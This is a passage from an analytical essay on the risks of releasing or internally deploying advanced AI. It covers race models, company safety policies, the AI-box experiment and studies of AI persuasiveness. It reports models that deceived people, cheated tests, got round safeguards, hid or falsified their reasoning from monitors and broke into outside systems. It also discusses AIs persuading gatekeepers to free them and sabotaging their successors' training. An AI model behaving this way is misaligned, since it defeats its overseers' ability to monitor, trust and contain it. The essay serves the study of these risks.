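Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse*, agrees with Bostrom and colleagues' argument but doubts that the curse matters much in many real situations. Most cities could probably afford to spray sulphates into the stratosphere to cool the planet, but a single city is very unlikely to do so over the rest of the world's objections, because countries have learned to negotiate such things. Other institutions tolerate individual errors and catch them later. For example, a researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should almost certainly pass it to the next stage of development, since many later stages exist to find side effects.

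Armstrong expects the curse to matter where such protections are missing, including for small risks of extreme harm, poorly regulated fields and new technologies. Armstrong puts future AI in all three categories.

How much later checks help depends on the kind of release. A tester who approves an AI for use by more staff is in much the same position as the drug researcher, as long as somebody keeps watching the AI and can withdraw it. Someone who publishes the weights has no later check to rely on. Bostrom and colleagues also consider the curse milder when people can undo a step, but warn that harm may come before anybody notices the problem.

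The essay *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* goes further than Armstrong. It starts from a concession by Bostrom and colleagues that their principle might have made the world worse if everyone had always followed it, because mavericks began much of what people now regard as progress. The essay's examples include Ignaz Semmelweis, who urged fellow doctors to wash their hands, and Harriet Tubman, who led people out of slavery. It argues that loyalty, conformity and the fear of punishment already discourage people from acting alone, so in most areas a further principle of conformity would just slow progress more. The essay accepts that some areas, such as weapons technology, call for particular caution, but argues that people already understand the danger there and that altruists acting alone are at most a small part of it.

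Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes of unilateral action better than its failures. They add in a 2013 draft that the many historical gambles on new ideas may have amounted to one large bet on science, which would make the good results weaker evidence than they appear. One reader of the essay objected that someone else would have invented the machine gun a little later if its inventor had refrained, whereas some newer technologies could end human history. The record of unilateral action can't include such a disaster, because no one would survive to record it.

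The essay seems right about most decisions people face. Its exception for weapons depends on people already understanding the danger, and people often disagree about whether a particular AI system is dangerous. But acting alone can also make AI safer. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out that if one state found and shared a way to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, other states would probably adopt it.

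### How well the model fits AI developers

Developers who publish weights currently act on their own judgment. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) reports that their safety practices differ widely and that there is no commonly adopted standard for deciding when to publish an advanced model. The think tank CFG makes the same point in *Can open-weight models ever be safe*.

Researchers also disagree widely about the danger. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026) cites data from more than 2,700 of them, of whom between 38% and 51% saw at least a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe. Wider disagreement makes the curse worse. If the typical error doubles, the chance that at least one of four people releases an AI with V = −1 rises from 50% to 77%. However, disagreement about AI in general is only weak evidence of how much two testers would disagree about one model after seeing the same results.

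The assumption of independent errors is harder to defend, because developers use many of the same tests and read the same research. In Anthropic's 2026 incidents, everyone involved mistakenly believed that the test environments were sealed. If half of the variance in each person's error comes from a shared source and V = −1, the chance of a harmful release by at least one of four people is 37% instead of 50%, and for 20 people it is 65% instead of 97%. Shared errors make the curse milder but also weaken some of the remedies. A majority vote can't correct a mistake that most of the voters have made, and people who relied on the same flawed test may only become more confident by talking to each other.

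Developers also don't all share the same aims. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an industry letter, compares open weights to open-source software, which gave everyone a foundation to build on. *Open Questions On Open Weights*, an essay on the letter, accepts that open weights let people truly own their AI, but warns that they also let criminals use it without a gatekeeper. Two people could agree on both effects and still disagree about whether to publish, because one cares more about freedom and the other about security. They would not be estimating the same V, so better evidence may not lead them to agree. Artzi (2026), in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, less charitably thinks that self-interest on all sides has largely taken over the debate.

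Some people don't even claim to want a good outcome. A month after OpenAI's GPT-4 came out, an open-source project turned it into an autonomous agent with instructions to "destroy humanity", according to *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023). Differences in aims make the formula less accurate, but whoever is most willing to release an AI still decides for everyone, whether that person is too optimistic, has unusual values or wants the money.

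Finally, the model assumes that a release has the same value whoever carries it out. That is reasonable for several operators guarding one AI, but rival developers have different AIs, and some may be safer than others. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes developers who each believe that their own safety measures are better than their rivals', which gives each an apparently altruistic reason to deploy first. They can't all be right, and learning that rivals are holding back would not necessarily make any of them more cautious, because a developer might treat that restraint as a chance to get ahead.

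## Competition between developers

Competition gives developers a reason to take risks they might not take otherwise. Being careful takes time, and a developer that expects the first powerful AI to bring enormous wealth or influence may not want to give its rivals that time. Even a developer that isn't greedy may hurry because it sincerely believes the world would be worse off if a rival won.

### A race to build the first AI

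*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models competition between AI developers as a race between n teams. Each team has a capability, c, which is a random number between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely. Each team also chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI succeeds rather than causing a disaster.

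A team can gain at most one point by giving up all its precautions. If capabilities range from 0 to 10, that point will seldom change who wins, but if they range from 0 to 0.1, it usually will. The top of the range, μ, therefore measures how much skill matters compared with taking risks.

Every team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins. If e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

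In the simplest version, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the truth, because research groups knew what resources they had but not how hard it would be to build an AI. Under this assumption, all n teams choose the same safety level, and each has a 1/n chance of winning.

Suppose one team lowers its safety level by a small amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s to the team, because its AI succeeds with probability s, while losing is worth s(1 − e). Each win taken from a rival is therefore worth se, and the team's average gain is εse/μ. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and if it would have won anyway, the probability that its AI causes a disaster is now higher by ε. This lowers its average payoff by ε/n.

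As long as the gain is larger than the cost, every team will cut its precautions a little, and then a little more. They stop when the two are equal, which happens when se/μ = 1/n, or:

s = μ/(en)

If μ/(en) is more than 1, the teams choose total safety. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no team can do better by changing its own choice while the others keep theirs.

The chance of a disaster is 1 − s. If μ and e are both 1, it is 50% with two teams and 80% with five. Extra teams raise the risk because each team is less likely to win, so it has less to lose by making its AI more dangerous. If e is 0.5, the chance falls to 0% with two teams and 60% with five. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggested building trust between teams and encouraging them to merge. They were less hopeful about changing μ, which depends mostly on the technology.

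### Why knowing more can raise the risk

You might expect teams to behave more sensibly if they knew how the race was going. In this model they behave worse. These are the chances of a disaster when μ is 1:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
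| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Suppose every team knows everything, and the leading team is ahead of the second by Δ. If the leader's safety level is s, the second team must choose a level below s − Δ to overtake it. Overtaking is therefore worth at most s − Δ to the second team, while staying behind is worth s(1 − e). Overtaking stops being worthwhile once s is no higher than Δ/e, so the leader lowers its safety level to that point. With a big enough lead, the leader can choose total safety. But if e is 1 and the lead is only 0.1, the leader's safety level is 0.1 and there is a 90% chance of a disaster. Teams can't respond this way if they don't know how close the race is.

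When each team knows only its own capability, the weak teams take the risks. A disaster is then likely only if all the teams are weak, since otherwise a stronger and more careful team wins. As μ grows, it becomes rare for all the teams to be weak. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and a μ of 2, the chance of a disaster is 33% if the teams know only their own capabilities and 42% if they also know each other's. For large enough μ, adding teams can make a disaster less likely, because a strong team is more likely to be among them.

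The result about information depends on some strong assumptions, including that even the tiniest lead guarantees victory. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022), a preliminary draft, instead models two competitors in a race where a small lead only improves the odds. Competitors who learn that they are close still cut corners, but those who learn that they are far apart compete less. Unless small leads are very decisive, the second effect is often larger, which makes it safer for capabilities to be public than for each competitor to know only its own.

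Emery and colleagues also dropped the assumption that only the winner's AI is dangerous. The more the loser's precautions matter, the higher the risk, partly because losers tend to be the ones cutting corners and partly because each competitor can rely on the other to be careful.

Emery and colleagues use the race for the atomic bomb as their historical example. The physicist Edward Teller feared that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and urged the American government to delay while scientists did more calculations. The calculations made this look improbable, but Teller and others still worried until after the first test. One reason the government pressed on was that it didn't know how far Germany had got. Emery and colleagues cite Daniel Ellsberg's claim that the project kept taking unnecessary risks even after it was clear that Germany would lose. If so, the caution lost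 during the race did not return when the race ended.

### From building to releasing

The race model describes competition to build an AI first and does not include containment. In the model, the winner's AI either succeeds or causes a disaster as soon as it exists, so nobody can test it and then decide whether to release it. A model of release needs to include that decision, what a developer gains by waiting, and what it expects its rivals to do in the meantime.

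Suppose two developers have each built and contained an equally capable AI. If either releases its AI today, there is an 80% chance of success and a 20% chance of a disaster. A year of testing would raise the chance of success to 95%. Whoever releases first wins, and if both release at the same time, each has an even chance of being first. These numbers are invented, but the values are the same as in the race model: 1 for a developer's own success, 0 for a disaster and 1 − e for a rival's success. If e is 0.2, the average result for one developer is:

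| | Its rival waits a year | Its rival releases today |
|---|---|---|
| It waits a year | 0.855 | 0.64 |
| It releases today | 0.80 | 0.72 |

Each developer does better to do whatever its rival is going to do. Both waiting and both releasing are therefore stable outcomes, and a lot depends on what the developers expect of each other. At this level of enmity, waiting makes sense if the chance of the rival releasing today is below about 41%. If e is 0.3, the chance has to be below 6%. When e is above about 0.32, each developer does better to release today whatever its rival does, even though both would prefer that both waited.

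A race to release can start even if no developer wants one, because a developer only has to suspect that its rival might go first. If each developer also thinks its own safety measures are better than its rival's, as in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, the rival's release looks even worse and waiting becomes harder to justify.

The example leaves out at least two important possibilities. A developer may release an AI only partially, and can then learn from that release and stop. A developer may also be able to get much of an AI's benefit without releasing it outside the company, which matters a great deal in 2026.

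### What company policies allow

Developers' public promises also matter because they can affect what developers expect of each other. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each have a safety policy describing the safeguards a dangerous model needs, and all three policies take into account what rivals do.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) allows OpenAI to lower the safeguards it requires for a dangerous kind of ability if another developer builds or releases a system with that kind of ability and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm rigorously that this has happened, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and acknowledge the change publicly. It must also remain "more protective than the other AI developer" and provide evidence of this. In its announcement, OpenAI wrote more bluntly that "we may adjust our requirements", and Fortune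 (2025) reported criticism of that line.

OpenAI also considers rivals in its ordinary decisions. When its Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel, judges whether a model's safeguards are good enough, it takes into account the risk that other companies' models already create. It can do this without confirming that outside conditions have changed or announcing anything. The panel only makes recommendations, which OpenAI's leadership can reject.

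In May 2026 OpenAI still described the framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company was rewriting the framework by August, after a new model called Astra came close to its highest threshold for hacking ability.

Anthropic made a bigger change in February 2026. Its earlier policy required it to stop training any model that crossed a set threshold unless it was sure the model was safe, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. An executive said it made no sense to make such commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead".

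Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now separates the company's own plans from its more demanding recommendations for the whole industry, which it doesn't promise to follow if other developers don't. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledges that this hasn't happened yet, but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

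Anthropic's remaining promises depend on its competitors. They mostly concern "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace all of the company's researchers at a competitive cost or that dramatically speed up AI progress. If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that nobody else will soon have one, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. If there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures, Anthropic will match or exceed them, and delay if it needs to. If a competitor finds a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at a similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to catch up, but won't necessarily delay.

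Anthropic makes no promise to delay in the case that most resembles a race, when a competitor is close behind and careless. Its promise to delay only while it has a significant lead is much like the behaviour of the leader in the race model, whose safety level is Δ/e. The company adds that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other situations, and it revised the policy in April 2026 to make this clearer. But rivals can rely much less on a promise to consider pausing than on a promise to pause.

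Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe the change broke the company's commitments. Some of them now give no weight to any AI company's promises about safety. That does real harm if waiting depends on trust. But a promise that a company would break under pressure also damages trust, and Anthropic at least told its rivals in advance.

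Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) considers rivals' models when testing whether a risk is acceptable, but has no separate procedure for dealing with reckless rivals. If other public models are just as capable and have few safeguards, Google DeepMind reasons that "the marginal risk added by our external deployment is likely low". It can also accept weaker security for a model's weights than it normally recommends, if this at least matches the security of similar models elsewhere. The company had previously warned that its adoption of its own rules might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the latest version, considers it an improvement overall, but objects that it still relies on the company's own judgment with little outside accountability. This reliance is a particular problem here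 because a company under competitive pressure has an interest in finding that its rivals' safeguards are poor.

### Does it follow that "we may release it too"?

These policies rest on versions of a common argument that someone will release a system like this anyway, so a developer does little harm by releasing its own. The argument is sometimes sound. If anyone can already get detailed help with a particular cyberattack from one unguarded model, a second model that gives the same help adds little. But the argument holds only if the other model is already available and about as capable, and if a second source adds little to the danger.

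The last condition often fails when the worry is what the AI itself might do. If one AI has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by pursuing goals its developers never intended, and a second AI independently has the same chance, the total risk is 19%, so the second release adds almost as much risk as the first. Google DeepMind seems to make this distinction. It counts other companies' models when it judges the danger of people misusing its own, but does not list them when it judges the danger from a model that can automate AI research or act against its developers' wishes (although it compares security levels in both cases). OpenAI's clause on rivals is broader, covering an AI's ability to improve itself as well as biological weapons and hacking. But it still requires OpenAI to judge that lowering a safeguard wouldn't meaningfully raise the overall risk, and an honest assessment should reveal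 this added risk.

It also matters whether someone else has already released a similar system or will only do so later. Even a release that is certain to happen eventually may be years away (about ten on average, if the chance is 10% a year). A developer that releases today because the outcome is inevitable loses those years, which people might have used to prepare defences or make the systems safer. OpenAI's clause mostly avoids this mistake because it requires confirmation that a rival has already acted, though it can be enough that the rival has built the system without releasing it.

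The belief that other developers will release can also be self-fulfilling, because each developer that holds it may conclude that it should release too. This couldn't happen so easily if all of them followed OpenAI's rule, since one would have to go first for some other reason. They also wouldn't keep undercutting one another, because each would have to stay more careful than the rival it was responding to. But the rest could end up only slightly more careful than the least careful developer, which is close to Anthropic's fear that the weakest protections will set the pace.

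Anthropic argues instead that careful developers need to stay at the forefront to do safety research and have influence. This argument doesn't depend on an extra release being harmless. It may be right, but it is mainly a reason to keep building capable models, which a company could do without releasing them. To justify a release, Anthropic would need to add that it can't stay at the forefront without the money or users that a release brings in. It would also need to be right that it is more careful than its rivals, which every developer would like to believe about itself.

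Competition has benefits that the race model leaves out. In *People must remain in control of the future* (2026), OpenAI's leaders credit it with driving progress, giving people choice and helping to prevent a concentration of power. The last benefit is an argument against the model's simplest remedy, having fewer teams. Merging everyone into a single project would end the race, but it would also put that project in charge of the only powerful AI. People who fear such a concentration of power would count a rival's success as a bad outcome, which can raise e and make the race more dangerous.

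### Models that companies are afraid to release

In the second half of 2026, there were also signs of pressure toward caution. In August, OpenAI announced that it was strengthening its safeguards and letting them guide the pace of development. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes this decision to the recent incident in which OpenAI's models broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and to early evidence about Astra's hacking ability.

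On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra met its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, the first of its models to do so. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, this means that, with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI was supposed to halt development of such a model until it had specified good enough safeguards. It responded with stronger safeguards for Astra's release, so reaching the highest threshold changed the conditions for release but didn't rule it out.

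Later that month OpenAI did shelve a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said that the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. It reportedly deceived people more and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks. The newsletter Moveable Feed, in *The AI Pause That Should Change the Question* (2026), called this one of the clearest recent examples of a company slowing down because it couldn't trust a model's behaviour.

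This is evidence against the simplest version of the race to release, in which competition always makes developers release the models they finish. But a model that deceives its users and does things they didn't ask for is also a poor product, so OpenAI might have held it back for commercial reasons alone. That makes the case weaker evidence of what a company would do with a model that was dangerous but worked very well. OpenAI also released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

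In *AI employees sound alarm*, a report for the news site Axios based on more than two dozen sources, Mills (2026) writes that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their companies' strongest unreleased models can be safely released. The sources said these models had been difficult or even impossible to contain or control in internal tests.

Two technical problems make this worse. Developers train models partly by rewarding them for passing tests, and more capable models get better at cheating, including by getting round safeguards. Researchers have relied on reading a model's written reasoning to catch bad intentions, but according to the sources, the most advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning or write misleading reasoning for the people monitoring them.

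Employees at AI companies have been debating whether to keep the most advanced models for internal use instead of releasing them to the public, and whether to train new ones at all. Some fear that executives will put profit ahead of safety. The news report doesn't establish how common these views are, because its sources are anonymous and worried employees may be more willing than contented ones to talk to a journalist. But it does show that some people inside these companies would consider withholding a very capable model rather than rushing to release it before a rival does.

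But a model kept inside the company is not necessarily contained. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The Hugging Face incident supports this, since the models involved had not been released. The spokesperson also said that the company's responsibility begins in training and includes how it uses models itself, and that it may hold back even when this is costly. Anthropic had delayed the early training of one recent model to improve security.

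### Why a leader might prefer internal use

In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, the podcaster and writer Patel (2026) expects the gap between internal and public models to grow even if nobody is worried about safety. Patel argues that if each generation of AIs helps build a better one, a process called recursive self-improvement, the leading company stands to earn far more by reaching superintelligence first than by selling a little more access to its current models.

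Releasing a model also takes a lot of work. The company has to build filters against misuse, design a product, arrange secure hosting with its partners, and deal with lawyers and publicity. It also has to train the model for tasks like making slides, which are no use for AI research. This work slows development of the next model. Patel thinks releases may also create political problems for the company if each new model threatens more jobs and the public or the government reacts. When progress speeds up, the same delay before release leads to a larger gap in ability between the internal model and the public one.

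Each developer in the example has a third option besides waiting or releasing, which is to use its AI inside the company straight away. If most of the prize comes from building the next AI, a developer can get most of it this way without a launch. It then has a competitive reason to loosen its internal restrictions, for example by giving the AI more computing power, more access to its code or less supervision.

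Patel considers letting an unreleased model build its successor more dangerous than releasing it to the public. A company that can't trust a model with the public shouldn't trust it to build the next one, because the model could corrupt the training data or leave security holes for its successors to use. Patel argues that the problems a company must solve before a public release are a subset of those it must solve before letting a model build its successor.

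That seems right about monitoring but not about misuse. The public includes criminals who will spend weeks trying to trick a model into helping with a weapon, while a company can choose its staff and watch what they do. A model might therefore be safe enough for a few hundred trusted researchers but not for millions of strangers. The comparison is much stronger when the danger comes from the model itself, because a model with its own goals doesn't need a criminal to misuse it, and a company's own network is a very good place to pursue those goals.

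Patel's remedy is to require a company to make a model public before using it to build a stronger one, as part of a waiting period. *Beware delaying public deployment*, an essay, gives other reasons to keep the gap small. It argues that public access to advanced AI gives society a better chance of understanding and reacting to it, makes power less concentrated, and lets people use it for safety research and coordination. If these arguments are right, more release would make the world safer than containment would. But they apply to models that a developer can monitor and withdraw, and are much weaker as arguments for publishing weights.

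Another proposal is to let competitors use each other's internal models. *Could internal model transparency tame the AI race*, a blog post, argues that companies would then have less reason to race towards self-improving AI, because they couldn't keep the benefits to themselves. Their rivals' safety teams could also test the models. In the race model, sharing would shrink the prize for winning, which should make everyone more careful, but it would also shrink the leader's lead, which makes the leader take fewer precautions. So the proposal helps only if the smaller prize increases caution by more than the smaller lead reduces it.

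### How tightly companies contain their internal models

Company policies have generally been less strict about internal use than about external release. Google DeepMind's framework requires safeguards to reduce the risk of misuse to an acceptable level only before external deployment. For models that could automate AI research, the requirement also covers high-risk internal deployment, but not further development. If a model is good enough at hacking, OpenAI's 2025 framework requires safeguards against misbehavior by the model before large-scale internal use. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which assesses AI companies' safety practices, advised OpenAI to evaluate the risks of internal use before it became widespread rather than afterwards.

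Developers have since tightened their controls somewhat. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) sets out separate safeguards for each stage: sandboxes during research, alignment tests and close monitoring for internal use, and protection against misuse once outsiders have access. Anthropic plans to log all critical AI development work and use AI to search the logs for suspicious behaviour by people or models. It also accepts that an AI used widely inside an AI company could interfere with how its successors are trained, or with the evidence people use to judge their safety.

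These measures are expensive. Constantin reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% to its computing costs. A company that is well ahead can afford that more easily than one whose rivals are a few weeks behind. Outsiders would probably notice if a company released a product without its usual safeguards, but they would find it much harder to tell whether it had reduced its internal monitoring. That makes OpenAI's rule about confirming what a rival has done hard to apply here. Companies would have to guess, and a worried company may overestimate how much its rivals have cut their monitoring.

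Competition therefore seems to push leading and trailing companies in different directions. A leader that believes it is close to self-improving AI has good reason to keep its best model to itself and use it as freely as it dares. It still needs income, so it will probably keep selling weaker or more restricted models. A company that is behind has less to gain from secrecy because it has no lead to protect. It may need customers or attention more, and publishing its model's weights could win users and hurt the leader's sales. This fits Sotala's point that startups have less to lose than established companies.

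If that is right, the first AI dangerous enough to need containment may be one the public cannot use. Its developer would have fewer users to monitor than if it had released the model, but those users would be under pressure to give the AI the access that makes it most useful. The public would be more likely to get a comparable AI from a competitor that is behind the leader, at a time the leader doesn't control.

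## Operators who are persuaded, sympathetic or disloyal

A company that keeps its best AI to itself still has to let some of its staff use it. These operators may be able to release the AI even if management has decided not to. An operator might sincerely misjudge how safe the AI is, be talked into releasing it, or come to feel that it deserves its freedom. Operators might also give other people access for reasons that have little to do with the AI.

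### The AI-box experiment

In the early 2000s, people often told Yudkowsky that a dangerous AI would be harmless on a sealed computer that could only exchange text with its programmers. He replied that an AI smarter than a human would persuade somebody to let it out. They usually answered that they could always say no, so he offered to play the AI and try to change their minds.

In the AI-box experiment, one person plays the AI and another plays a gatekeeper who has the power and the right to release it. They exchange text messages for at least two hours. Under the rules Yudkowsky wrote up in 2002, the person playing the AI may lie and manipulate but can't offer real bribes or make real threats. The gatekeeper has to let the AI out willingly, so being tricked into typing the words of release doesn't count. The gatekeeper can resist in any way, including by being illogical or dropping out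 of character, but has to keep talking.

The AI's player also decides what happens in the fictional world. If the gatekeeper demands a cure for cancer, the AI can hand one over, and both players must treat it as real. Afterwards, the players may reveal only the result unless both agree to reveal more.

Yudkowsky played the first two games in March and July 2002, before he had written most of these rules. He promised the gatekeepers $10 and $20 if they kept him in the box, and both let him out. His later essay *Shut up and do the impossible!* describes three more games, against people who offered him thousands of dollars if he could persuade them. He won the first and lost the next two, so gatekeepers released him in three of the five games. He then stopped, partly because he didn't like the person he became when he started to lose.

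Other people have had mixed results. A player called Tuxedage played the AI four times in 2013 and won once. In *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, Tuxedage says that victories for the AI are the exception and advises gatekeepers to resist any sympathy for it. The gatekeeper who lost soon stopped believing that releasing the AI had been right, and described wanting to let it out as a temporary phase. Tuxedage then played two more gatekeepers, with $750 depending on a win, and estimated the chances of winning at 90% and 85%. *AI Box Experiment Update #3* reports that both gatekeepers held out but said afterwards that they had come close to giving in.

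In 2015 a player called pinkgothic won an AI box game against a gatekeeper who had put the chance of that at zero. *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* (Datawitch, 2024) describes a game in which the gatekeeper started out certain of winning and gave in after about four hours. No money was at stake, and the two players lived together.

### What the games can and can't tell us

Yudkowsky calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence", with good reason. Three releases among his five gatekeepers would fit a true rate of anywhere from about 15% to 95% even if the gatekeepers had been a random sample, which they were not. His first two opponents had told him they couldn't imagine any argument that would move them, and people that confident may not have prepared much. Published games may also be a biased sample. Two readers of Datawitch's post mentioned they had won as gatekeepers,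 and one wondered how many people never report a result they consider predictable.

The secrecy makes the results harder to judge, because outsiders can't tell whether a gatekeeper gave in to the fictional AI or had some other reason, such as wanting people to take the dangers of AI more seriously. Yudkowsky wanted secrecy because he expected people who read a transcript to decide that they would never have fallen for that particular argument, when a different one might have worked on them. For some of Tuxedage's games, a third person read the logs and confirmed that the players had followed the rules. This check excludes some forms of cheating but doesn't show why a gatekeeper gave in.

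The published log from 2015 is unusually useful. In *How To Win The AI Box Experiment (Sometimes)*, pinkgothic describes playing a friendly AI that wanted to help people and was desperate to escape. One reader said they would never have done what the gatekeeper did if they had been concerned that the AI might be unfriendly. Yudkowsky had predicted this reaction, but the same reader also thought the log showed convincingly that somebody would do it.

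A gatekeeper who gave in during these games lost some money and pride, whereas an operator who releases a dangerous AI might die. Yudkowsky won both games in which the gatekeeper stood to gain $20 or less by refusing, but lost two of the three with thousands of dollars at stake. Higher stakes may have made the gatekeepers more stubborn, but five games are far too few to be sure. Some of Datawitch's readers offered to bet $10,000 against $1,000 that nobody could make them release the AI.

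Real operators can also walk away, ask a friend or take a week to think, none of which would help a gatekeeper in the game. The AI player has another large advantage in the game because it can make its own evidence true. One of the gatekeepers who beat Tuxedage had insisted on controlling the fictional world himself, because he thought he might have to release an AI if its story included extraordinary safety precautions.

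Other differences make the game too easy for the gatekeeper. A human plays the AI and has only a few hours, while an operator might talk to a real AI for eight hours a day over several years. A real AI could also escape by trickery or by persuading a cleaner who has a phone, both of which the game's rules exclude. Most importantly, it might never have to ask for its freedom. One of Datawitch's readers pointed out that AI companies' staff read a model's answers and then decide whether it is safe to release. A deceptive AI could give the answers that a safe one would, and the person who approved it might not notice any persuasion.

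The games show that some people who are sure they could never be persuaded are wrong. That makes "I would just say no" a poor containment plan, but a developer can't use the games to estimate what fraction of its operators would give in.

### One gatekeeper or several

Yudkowsky suggested variants with a committee of gatekeepers but said he didn't have time to run them. Whether a committee is safer than one person depends on how many members have to agree. Suppose there are five gatekeepers, the AI talks to each of them separately, and each has the same independent chance of giving in:

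| Who must agree to the release | Chance of release if each gives in 20% of the time | If each gives in 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| A single gatekeeper | 20% | 60% |
| Any one of five | 67% | 99% |
| At least three of five | 6% | 68% |
| All five | 0.03% | 8% |

If any one of five gatekeepers can release the AI, it only has to persuade the least resistant one, whereas if all five must agree, it also has to persuade the most stubborn. Requiring a majority vote is safer than relying on one gatekeeper only if each gatekeeper is more likely than not to resist. If the AI can usually persuade a single gatekeeper, it is even more likely to persuade a majority.

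The very low figure for five unanimous gatekeepers is correct only if their decisions are independent, which they may not be. If there is a 5% chance that the AI has an argument that works on everybody, adding gatekeepers can't bring the chance of release below 5%. The first gatekeepers to be convinced may also help convince the rest. But a gatekeeper who notices an attempt at manipulation can warn the others, so an AI runs a greater risk of exposure when it approaches several people than when it approaches one.

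One of Yudkowsky's variants is closer to real computer systems. Each gatekeeper is physically able to free the AI alone, but they are only supposed to do it together, so the AI would need to persuade just one of them to break the rule. If a single engineer can open the connection, a company with a strict approval committee may therefore be in the "any one of five" row without realising it.

### How persuasive AI models are now

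Researchers no longer need a human to play the AI. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison of AI with skilled human persuaders so far. It reports four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations. In the first, people rated their agreement with a political proposal from 0 to 100, chatted for about 14 minutes with a human or an AI trying to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again.

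The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win bonuses of up to £1,000. They shifted people's views by 8.3 points more than an unrelated chat did, and the AI models shifted them by another 4.6 points. Across the first two experiments, 48% of the people who had opposed a proposal supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the group of persuaders.

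*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar advantage. In an experiment on attitudes to immigration, the average effect of four models was about 50% larger than that of the human comparison.

AIs can affect people's behaviour as well as their opinions. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) criticises earlier experiments for measuring only beliefs. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) describes two studies in which 14,779 British adults talked to models that urged them to sign real petitions under their own names or donate to the organisations behind them. Hackenburg and colleagues gave people a £1 bonus and had either an AI or a professional fundraiser ask them to donate some of it to charity. The fundraisers raised the average donation by about 7 pence, and the AI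 raised it by about 21 pence.

These effects are large for a short conversation, but they fall far short of control over what someone believes. Suppose an operator is 30% sure that an AI is safe and needs to be 90% sure before releasing it. If persuasion added 13 points, roughly what the AIs achieved on political questions, the operator would be only 43% sure. Persuasion is most likely to lead to a release when the operator was already close to their threshold.

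But a modest effect on everybody matters more when any one person can release the AI. In Bostrom and colleagues' model of the unilateralist's curse, there is about a 50% chance that at least one of four people wrongly releases an AI when the harm is as large as a typical error in judging it. If the AI makes each of them more optimistic by half of a typical error, the chance rises to 77%.

The AIs seem to have won by writing more. They wrote an average of 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited an AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had practised against the unrestricted version. A developer could impose the same limit on a contained AI, but this would make the AI less useful, and its operators would still be talking to something as persuasive as a champion debater.

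Conversations with more factual claims tended to be more persuasive, whether or not the claims were true. People were also poor at telling when their partner was making things up. That is worrying for operators who have to judge a system that knows more about the subject than they do.

The participants were paid volunteers discussing public policy, with no reason to be wary. An operator who knows that the AI may want to get out should be harder to persuade. But just knowing that they are talking to a machine might not protect operators much, since Hackenburg and colleagues note that labelling messages as AI-generated hasn't made them less persuasive.

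Experience could help operators resist persuasion. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) found that an AI could outdo humans who were paid to persuade, but that people followed its advice less over repeated interactions once they had seen that it was unreliable. This is more reassuring about an AI that often misleads its operators than about one that gives excellent advice for a year and misleads them once.

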